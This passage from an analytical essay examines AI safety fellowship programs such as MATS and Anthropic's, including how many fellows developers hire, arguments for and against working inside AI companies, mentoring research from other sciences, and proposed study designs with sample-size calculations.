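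The share of a team's new staff who came through the program is a better measure of how much the company depends on it. In 2025, fellows and similar collaborators made up most of the Alignment Science team's recent hires, so by this measure the team depended heavily on the program.

#### What the other fellows get

Anthropic's fellowship also benefits people the company doesn't hire, which suggests that recruiting isn't its only purpose. Most fellows don't join Anthropic, but they still get four months of pay, compute and supervision, and many leave with a publication. Over 65% of fellows published and about 35% joined, so at least 30% published without joining, even if every hire had a paper. That is about 60 people out of 200, though the two percentages may not cover quite the same group.

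Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to work full-time on safety elsewhere, which could mean more than it hired or just a good number in addition. If 100 of the other 130 work in safety, the program is training people for the whole field, but if 20 do, most of the fellows Anthropic didn't hire have left safety research or gone back to what they did before. The company presumably knows the number and could publish it.

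#### What fellows would have done otherwise

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is weak enough that someone who had planned the same paper for a year could honestly choose it. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Kidd argues that people should judge programs like MATS by how much they accelerate careers, not by how many people they convert to the field. Training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. In his view, without MATS a fellow would realistically have to get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers an email. On this account, many fellows would have entered the field anyway, but later or with worse supervision.

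MATS holds itself to the right standard, which it described to candidates for the analyst job as "counterfactual, marginal impact". It admitted to them that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". Kidd has discussed choosing fellows at random from the applicants, which could show within 6 to 18 months how much the program achieves. He thought the risk would fall on the wider world rather than the participants, presumably because some places would go to people who would contribute less.

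Suppose Anthropic has hired 70 fellows. In a hypothetical split, 30 would have joined the company anyway, 20 would have gone to other safety organizations, and 20 would have stayed outside the field. The program then gives Anthropic 40 extra employees and takes 20 from other safety organizations, so the field gains 20. If all 70 would otherwise have gone to METR, the conversion rate would be the same, but the field would gain nobody.

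### Is it good for safety when fellows join a developer?

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree sharply about whether joining a developer makes it safer. If it does, a program that leads many fellows to developers helps the field, but if joining makes matters worse, the same high conversion rate is a reason for concern, however well the program treats its fellows.

#### The case for staying away

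One critic advises against taking a job at a frontier developer, even on a safety team, whenever a software engineer asks. The critic argues that these companies mostly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and thinks none of them has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people. In the critic's view, their safety work mostly makes it easier to keep building larger models or gives the companies an excuse to do so.

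The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it ended up making chatbots good enough to sell. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's early staff also sped up AI development, and that the safety reasons they gave for doing so were flawed.

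The critic also doubts that a newcomer could change a company from within or warn the public. The most sensitive information goes to senior staff, not newcomers. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and will be tempted to keep waiting for proof that outsiders can't dismiss. The critic also doesn't accept that a developer is a good place to learn, because anyone who can get hired there can probably do good research elsewhere already.

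Kidd accepts part of this. He said in the interview that "all safety work is capabilities work", and was undecided whether developing the feedback method so early had been a mistake. But he thought someone else would soon have invented it. He also saw no practical way to do safety research that never helps anyone build stronger models, short of a secret laboratory with huge resources and perfectly loyal staff.

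This weakens the case for refusing the job in particular. If Lena publishes a method for catching sabotage while working at a nonprofit, every developer can use it the next day, so she would have helped their business without joining any of them. The critic still has a point about unpublished results. A binding agreement may keep an employee from sharing what she has learned with researchers elsewhere, whereas a fellow who publishes from a nonprofit helps everybody.

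#### The case for working inside

Defenders of these jobs mostly expect somebody to build very powerful AI. If so, it matters a great deal whether the company that builds it has a good safety team. Some work also requires access that outsiders don't have.

Fellowships may improve those teams as well as enlarge them. A MATS mentor can watch a fellow work for six months or more before hiring her, and can see how much she cares about AI risk as well as how well she codes. Some supporters would prefer that even the people who build more capable models had been through such a program, because former fellows would be more likely to take the risks seriously.

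Kidd also argued that a company whose model is nearly as good as the best one, but clearly safer, proves that its rivals could make safer models too. Regulators and insurers can then hold the rivals to that standard, and the rivals can no longer claim that it can't be met. The argument depends on the safer company's models staying nearly as good as the best, so it also gives that company a reason to keep racing.

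The critic replies that developers put far more effort into making AI powerful than into controlling it, and that one additional researcher won't change that. Whether this objection holds depends on what the researcher does. One more person on a team of several hundred may change little, but one Anthropic fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks became a key part of the company's safeguards.

Access to the newest models is a reason to join a developer for some kinds of research but not for others. Kidd thinks that most interpretability research doesn't need them, because the free models now match what the leading companies had not long ago. He makes an exception for research on whether a weaker model can supervise a much stronger one. So a fellow who learned interpretability from a developer's mentor doesn't have to join that developer to do it well.

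Another problem is that many fellows hear the case for working at an AI developer from researchers who already work at one. A skeptic in one discussion of MATS doubted that such researchers can judge whether taking these jobs does good, since keeping their own depends on not concluding that it does harm. The researchers' arguments may be right, but a fellow would be wise to hear the other side from someone who doesn't work at a developer.

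#### The staff that other organizations need

A third view is that developers' safety teams do useful work but other organizations need the people more. Evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute check what developers do. If developers hire the best newcomers, fewer people will be able to do this checking. The commenter in AI policy who questioned where MATS fellows wanted to work argued that one more recruit adds less at a developer than at a government institute, because developers are so popular and pay so well.

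Leading AI developers can pay much more than nonprofits. Kidd estimated that a junior engineer at a leading developer might earn around $350,000 a year. Research scientists at FAR AI, a nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000 when he last knew, though he thought their pay might have risen since. He estimated that METR pays more than $300,000 for most jobs, so at least one nonprofit can nearly match a developer's starting salary. But nonprofits can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than the salary.

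The effect of Anthropic's hiring on the rest of the field depends on the field's size, which is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year and another 500 on non-technical work. If Anthropic has hired 70 fellows, that equals about 12% of the technical researchers. Kidd has put the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 people, which would make the 70 fellows 2 to 4% of the total. If all of them had been about to join independent organizations, a 12% loss would be serious, but a loss of 2 to 4% would be much easier to absorb.

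Independent organizations may not be short of newcomers. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Kidd said applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. Hiring managers told MATS they had money and vacancies, but most applicants weren't good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them. They wanted people who could soon lead a project or a team.

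That supports the argument for working inside a developer if developers train such people and they later leave. A researcher who moves to METR after three years at Anthropic brings experience that METR finds hard to hire. Clay could check the same profiles again in a few years for such moves. But the same point also strengthens the complaint, because the fellows who could lead a team within a year are the ones a developer is most likely to want. An evaluator that loses one of them can't replace her with three beginners, since it would have nobody to supervise them.

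MATS staff have suggested that some of this happens without anyone intending it. A fellow who sees two jobs as equally useful will reasonably take the one with better pay and conditions. She has no reason to consider that other fellows are making the same choice, or that an evaluator has just lost its fourth candidate in a row.

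## What studies in other sciences show about a mentor's effect

Nobody has published a controlled study of an AI safety fellowship. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 training programs, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. Only two reported the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort started.

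Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, noted that about 30% of respondents to MATS's alumni survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have entered the field anyway, so the survey may partly measure whom MATS admits rather than how it helps them.

Researchers have studied mentors much more carefully in biomedicine, mathematics and a few other fields. Most of these studies measure success rather than choice of topic.

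### Do young scientists copy their advisers' attitudes?

In the study closest to the question of steering, *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) tracked the training and later work of academic biomedical scientists. They examined whether scientists whose advisers patented went on to patent too, treating this as a sign that the scientists had adopted their advisers' attitude toward commercial science.

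A student who hopes to start a company may look for an adviser who patents, which would be selection. Liu and colleagues argued that such matching is only "partially deliberate", because people choose each other for the few things that matter most to the working relationship and are then exposed to attitudes they never considered. A student might pick an adviser for her work on one protein and find out later that she files a patent every year.

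They used inverse probability of treatment weighting to correct for the deliberate part. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 students were already interested in business. The table shows how many students later patented an invention.

| Students | With a patenting adviser | With another adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Already interested in business | 20 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| Not interested | 2 of 10 | 4 of 40 |

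Overall, 44% of the students with patenting advisers patented, compared with 16% of the others, a gap of 28 points. Much of that gap arises because the interested students mostly went to patenting advisers. The method gives more weight to students whose type of adviser was unusual for their level of interest. An uninterested student with a patenting adviser counts five times (50 ÷ 10), and an interested one counts 1.25 times (50 ÷ 40). After weighting, both groups of advisers have the same mix of students, and the rates become 35% and 25%, so the adviser accounts for 10 points of the original gap and selection for the other 18.

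Weighting can only correct for interests that somebody recorded. Liu and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes people toward one type of adviser but has no other connection to the outcome. In a fellowship, it might be a mentor's parental leave, which sends some fellows to a different mentor for reasons unrelated to their own plans. However, nobody can fully prove that the variable has no other connection to the outcome. Liu and colleagues concluded from both methods and the qualitative evidence they collected that young scientists adopt their advisers' orientation toward commercial science.

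This is good evidence that a mentor can pass on an attitude the newcomer didn't choose the mentor for. It applies less well to the choice of research topic. Someone who joins the Anthropic stream at MATS knows who employs the mentors and roughly what they study, so topic and employer are part of the deliberate match. The finding applies better to opinions on questions Lena hadn't thought about when she applied, such as whether to publish a method that could help attackers, or how much a staged test proves about a model's intentions. Surveys of fellows have mostly not covered such opinions.

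### When chance decides who gets which mentor

Random assignment removes the need for such corrections. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students mentored by an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurship, and the effect was greater for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs.

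So mentors can influence what kind of career people choose, even among people who all signed up for the same class. If the result about parents carries over, developer staff would have the most influence on newcomers who know nobody else in the field. But the experiment doesn't show how the entrepreneurs had this effect. They may have inspired the students, taught them something useful or introduced them to young companies that were hiring. A mentor from a developer could do all three, and it would matter a great deal which one was responsible. The students also had less at stake than a fellow who has quit a job to take part.

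Between 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government removed about 18% of all mathematics professors in Germany from their posts (Times Higher Education, *A lesson from history*, 2010). Some departments lost eminent mathematicians, and their doctoral students lost teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' talent. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these losses as a natural experiment to estimate how faculty quality affects a student's career.

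He measured quality in standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation takes a department from average to better than about 84% of the others. That rise increased a student's chance of

- publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points,
- becoming a full professor by 10 points, and
- having any citations over a lifetime by 16 points.

These effects are large, and selection is a poor explanation for them because the students hadn't chosen to lose their professors. The main doubt is whether the dismissals harmed students only by lowering faculty quality. Departments also shrank, and persecution must have disrupted work and friendships in ways that measures of faculty quality miss. Waldinger also estimated the effect on how far students got, not on what they chose to study, so his results support the claim that good mentors help students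 but don't show that mentors influence their choice of topic.

Age might change the result. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local colleagues made no difference to professors' productivity, though the quality of their coauthors did. He reasoned that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. Many safety fellows are older than doctoral students, and some have had whole careers as engineers. But they are new to AI safety and may have no contacts there, so even an older fellow could be more like a student than a professor in this respect.

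Fellowships occasionally produce similar accidents on a small scale. According to the unsigned *MATS fellow selection*, three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 cohort. Any fellow who had hoped to join one of these streams and went to another got a different mentor partly by chance. Three streams are too few for a study, but MATS could record every such case and combine them after several years.

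### Protégés who leave their mentor's topic

The largest studies of mentoring rely on matching because they have no such chance event to use. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They put mentors into groups of six with nearly identical records on 11 measures, including citations, number of students, field and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize.

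Ma and colleagues assumed that mentors with equal reputations attract equally talented students, but that a future prizewinner has an additional, not yet recognized skill that her students can learn. Among students who graduated before the prize, those of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as those of equally reputed mentors who did not win. After a regression that controlled for other differences, they were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the National Academy of Sciences.

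The two groups of protégés got first jobs at universities of nearly the same rank, which supports the assumption about talent. But students in a field often know which of six similar professors has the best ideas years before a prize committee does, so part of the remaining advantage may be selection. The regression also controls for the protégés' own citations and number of coauthors, which their mentors may have influenced, so the 2.1 may overstate or understate a mentor's total effect.

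They also found that for about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. The order then reversed, so an evaluation that stopped after two years would have made the better mentors look worse.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés were more successful when they studied topics their mentors had not and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. They suggested that protégés had learned tacit knowledge about selecting problems and presenting results, which they could apply to a new subject. If so, a mentor can improve a newcomer's research taste without passing on a topic.

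The result about topics is only a correlation, so it does not establish that interpretation. Researchers who are already doing well can more easily move away from their mentor's topics, and a protégé may stay close to those topics because nobody else has offered funding.

#### Later studies disagree about how far to go

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each pair's papers into topics based on which papers other researchers cite together. They defined independence as the share of a mentee's topics that the mentor never published on, so a mentee who works on two of the mentor's topics and two others scores 0.5.

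Xing and colleagues found that long-term impact was highest when scientists' research was moderately distant from their mentor's, and lower at both extremes. The most cited scientists often started in one of their mentor's secondary areas and developed their own direction from there. This qualifies an earlier finding by Ma and colleagues that success simply rose with distance. However, Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so their data exclude people who followed their mentors and then left science, as well as people who worked independently of their mentors and failed.

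Other results depend on how success is measured. Liénard and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied biomedical researchers who had trained under a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral one. Trainees were more likely to get an independent position if they combined the ideas of two mentors whose work differed. Among those who got one, researchers whose work resembled their graduate mentor's trained more people. If newcomers who stay close to a mentor train more successors, the mentor's agenda could spread even though independent researchers win more prizes.

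Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighboring fields and found that students with several supervisors went on to train more students than those with one. But when the supervisors' expertise differed widely, students were more likely to train either many students of their own or none. A fellow with one mentor from a developer and another from a university might likewise be more likely to end up at one of these extremes.

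In computer science, the field nearest to AI safety, *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) reports that people who kept working with their advisers after the doctorate had less academic success. This may be because people who are struggling keep working with their advisers longer. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) associates early-career advisers with more productive students, and later-career advisers with students who did more disruptive research. Most fellowship mentors would count as early-career because the field is young. However, this study doesn't separate the effects of mentoring from those of selection either.

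None of these estimates applies directly to a four-month fellowship. A fellow typically leaves with one paper, so her independence score would be either 0 or 1 and would mean little. The studies are still relevant to whether she should stay on the mentor's topic for long. In other sciences, the most successful people, on average, started near a mentor's work and then moved some distance away. Fellows who join the mentor's team may find moving away harder, because the topic becomes their job.

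### Training with a company's money

University advisers rarely have a commercial stake in what a student concludes, so research on industry ties fills a gap in the mentoring studies. Behrens and Gray (2001), in *Unintended consequences of cooperative research*, surveyed engineering graduate students whose projects had industry sponsors, government sponsors or no outside sponsor. They found little sign that industry sponsorship reduced the academic freedom students experienced.

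That is mildly reassuring about open pressure, but it is weaker evidence about steering. Students who dislike company work can avoid it, and students who have come to share a sponsor's priorities won't feel constrained by them. Lena, for example, would report complete freedom after sixteen weeks of learning to prefer sabotage research.

Industrial doctorates look more like fellowships. Under France's CIFRE scheme, a company employs a doctoral student for three years, with help from the state, and shares the supervision with a public laboratory. But comparing the later jobs of CIFRE graduates with those of other doctoral graduates can't isolate the company's effect, because students who want a career in industry are more likely to choose the scheme. It would be fairer to compare them with students whose company withdrew at the last minute. CIFRE students also have a supervisor outside the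 company, a safeguard that Anthropic's program lacks.

The best evidence that industry contact during training has a lasting effect comes from medicine. In the early 2000s, some American medical schools began to restrict gifts from drug companies. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*, King, Essick and colleagues (2013) studied 14 of these schools. They compared the prescribing of doctors who had trained under the restrictions with that of earlier graduates of the same schools, then compared this difference with the one at similar schools without restrictions.

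Relative to older drugs, doctors who had trained under restrictions on gifts prescribed a new stimulant at less than half the expected rate and a new antipsychotic at about a quarter of it. There was no clear difference for a new antidepressant. The study design accounts for fixed differences between schools, but a school may have started teaching students to be skeptical of marketing when it restricted gifts. The estimates were also imprecise.

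If the finding is right, small gifts during training affected professional judgment years later. Contact with a developer is far more intense than a free lunch, so it could have a larger effect. The effect could also be smaller, because fellows know exactly who is paying them and choosing a research problem takes much more thought than prescribing a familiar drug. A developer's mentor may also teach a fellow most of what she knows about research, whereas a drug company's gifts rarely teach a medical student anything she needs.

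A developer combines roles that these studies examine separately. It provides the mentor and the money, may hire the fellow, and often makes the models she studies. The nearest medical equivalent would be a doctor who trains inside a drug company on its stipend, hopes to work there, and spends her training testing the safety of its drugs. Nobody in the studies above was in that position. Their results all make some influence more plausible, but they can't be added up to reliably estimate how large that influence is.

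#### How long a first placement lasts

Hiring figures may overstate a developer's influence on fellows' careers if the fellows it hires soon leave. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) follows participants in Year Up United, an American job-training program that places people in well-paid sectors. Five years after enrolling, only 10% were still at the firm where the program first placed them.

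The other 90% had moved on, yet the study concludes that effective programs raise earnings by starting people on a career path that continues to increase their pay after they change jobs. Gains were also larger where more participants got jobs in the target sector, though places with more such jobs may have differed in other ways. Similarly, a fellow's first job may determine their kind of career more than their long-term employer. A fellow could leave Anthropic after three years and spend the next twenty at other developers. The 10% figure comes from workers starting out in ordinary office jobs, so it is a poor guide to how long AI researchers stay, particularly since researchers may own shares in their employer. It mainly shows why a follow-up should continue past the first job.

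### A study that would answer the question

Two study designs could separate the effects of selection from a program's or mentor's influence on fellows. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would show what the program as a whole adds. Randomly assigning fellows among mentors they would be happy to have would show what difference a mentor from an AI developer makes.

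#### Comparing people around the admission line

Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design. If a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more, an applicant with 71 is probably no better than one with 69, but only the first gets a place. A sudden jump in career outcomes at 70 would then be an effect of the program. The programs already have the scores, and most people's later jobs and papers are public. However, applicants provided their details for a selection decision, so a program would need new consent or a legal review before using them for this study.

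The design relies on scores being a poor guide to small differences in ability. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made when they started out and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two applicants therefore says little about which is better.

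MATS is harder to study this way, because applicants who pass its central score line must still be chosen by a stream. *MATS fellow selection* found that in summer 2026, streams almost never ranked the lowest-scoring tenths of the applicants who reached them. Applicants just above the line therefore had almost no chance of a place, much like those just below it. Some applicants also advanced despite scoring below the line, and streams ranked about 11% of one such group, according to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, from the same unsigned series.

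At MATS, researchers could usefully compare the last applicants each stream accepted with the first ones it waitlisted. The same mentors had judged both groups. MATS had about 63 people on its waitlist that summer, roughly half as many as got offers.

#### How many people it would take

Suppose that 25% of the people who narrowly miss a place work for an AI developer two years later, and that the program raises this to 35%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

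n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hiring rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 326

The study would need about 650 people in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Hired without the program | Hired with it | People needed in each group |
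|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | about 1,250 |
| 25% | 35% | about 330 |
| 25% | 40% | about 150 |
| 25% | 45% | about 90 |

If each MATS cohort supplied 60 people from just above the line and 60 from the waitlist, the ten-point study would take six cohorts, or two years at three cohorts a year. That is optimistic, because 60 is half of everyone with an offer, and many of them wouldn't be near the line. The analysis would therefore have to adjust for how highly the streams ranked people, and rank is closely correlated with admission. If people are spread evenly on both sides of the line, only a quarter of the variation in admission remains after this adjustment, so the study would need four times as many people, or about 2,600 from 22 cohorts.

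Some people with offers will also decline, and some on the waitlist will eventually get in. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second take part, their participation rates differ by only 70 percentage points. A ten-point effect on participants would then appear as a seven-point difference between the groups, and the sample would have to double to detect it. Others on the waitlist may join Astra or Anthropic's program, where they could meet the same mentors or their colleagues. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds over the next-best fellowship, which is worth knowing but differs from its effect compared with no fellowship.

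Pooling several programs, as Thomas-Walters suggests, would make the numbers manageable, at the cost of not knowing which program caused what.

Anthropic is in a much better position to learn whether its program recruits people who wouldn't otherwise have joined. If 5% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place later joined the company, compared with 35% of fellows, a study could detect a gap that large with about 25 people in each group. Anthropic presumably knows whom it nearly admitted and whom it later hired, so it could make this comparison now. Little or no gap would be just as informative, because it would mean the fellowship mostly gives the company an early look at people it would have hired anyway.

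#### Drawing lots among acceptable mentors

Comparing applicants on either side of the admission cutoff can't separate the effect of the mentor's employer from the effects of the rest of the program, such as the stipend, the office and the other fellows. Separating them would require randomly assigning some fellows to mentors from developers and others to mentors from nonprofits or universities. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) outlines a general version of this experiment, in which juniors are randomly matched with mentors, subject to eligibility and capacity limits. It also suggests varying how many juniors each mentor has, independently of who the mentor is. This would be useful here because a developer employee who mentors five fellows may influence each one less than a professor who mentors one.

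In a fellowship, mentors would first list the applicants they'd be glad to supervise, and applicants would list the mentors they'd accept. When at least two mentors of different types had listed an applicant who had also listed them, a lottery would choose between those mentors. This partly answers an objection from Kidd of MATS, who has pointed out that mentors volunteer their time, that the best ones want only the strongest fellows, and that MATS can't make them take anyone. The lottery would never give a mentor a fellow she had rejected, although she might lose her favorite. Kidd also thinks a weaker match does real harm when very powerful AI may be only a few years away, and the lottery could still produce weaker matches.

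If 40 of the 120 fellows in each MATS cohort qualified, a ten-point difference in hiring by developers would take 17 cohorts to detect, or almost six years. A 20-point difference would take five cohorts. These figures assume that fellows under the same mentor are otherwise independent, which they probably aren't. A study with few mentors could mistake the influence of one persuasive person at Google DeepMind for an effect of the company, so it would need many mentors of each type as well as many fellows.

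A mentor's effect on fellows' research topics may be easier to study than the effect on their jobs, because interest is a matter of degree. Fellows could divide 100 points among twenty research problems according to how much each deserves their time. They would do this before learning who their mentor is, at the end of the fellowship, and again after one, two and five years. Detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations toward problems that developer staff work on would take about 175 people in each group. If the first answers correlate 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them reduces this to about 112 per group, or six cohorts. Whoever sorts the fellows' later papers by topic shouldn't know who the mentors were.

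The researchers would also have to follow people who leave the field. Otherwise, a program that drove away everyone who disagreed with its mentors would seem to have persuaded them. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job. To check this, the researchers could ask each hiring manager, at the time of hiring, who the second choice was and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

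Both designs are least informative about the top-ranked applicants. The admission-line comparison describes applicants who almost missed out, but a program may care most about the three or four who will found organizations or lead teams. Those few would probably have entered the field without help, so the program may have less effect on whether they work on AI safety. It could still change what they work on, and a researcher who later leads a team will pass that choice on to others.
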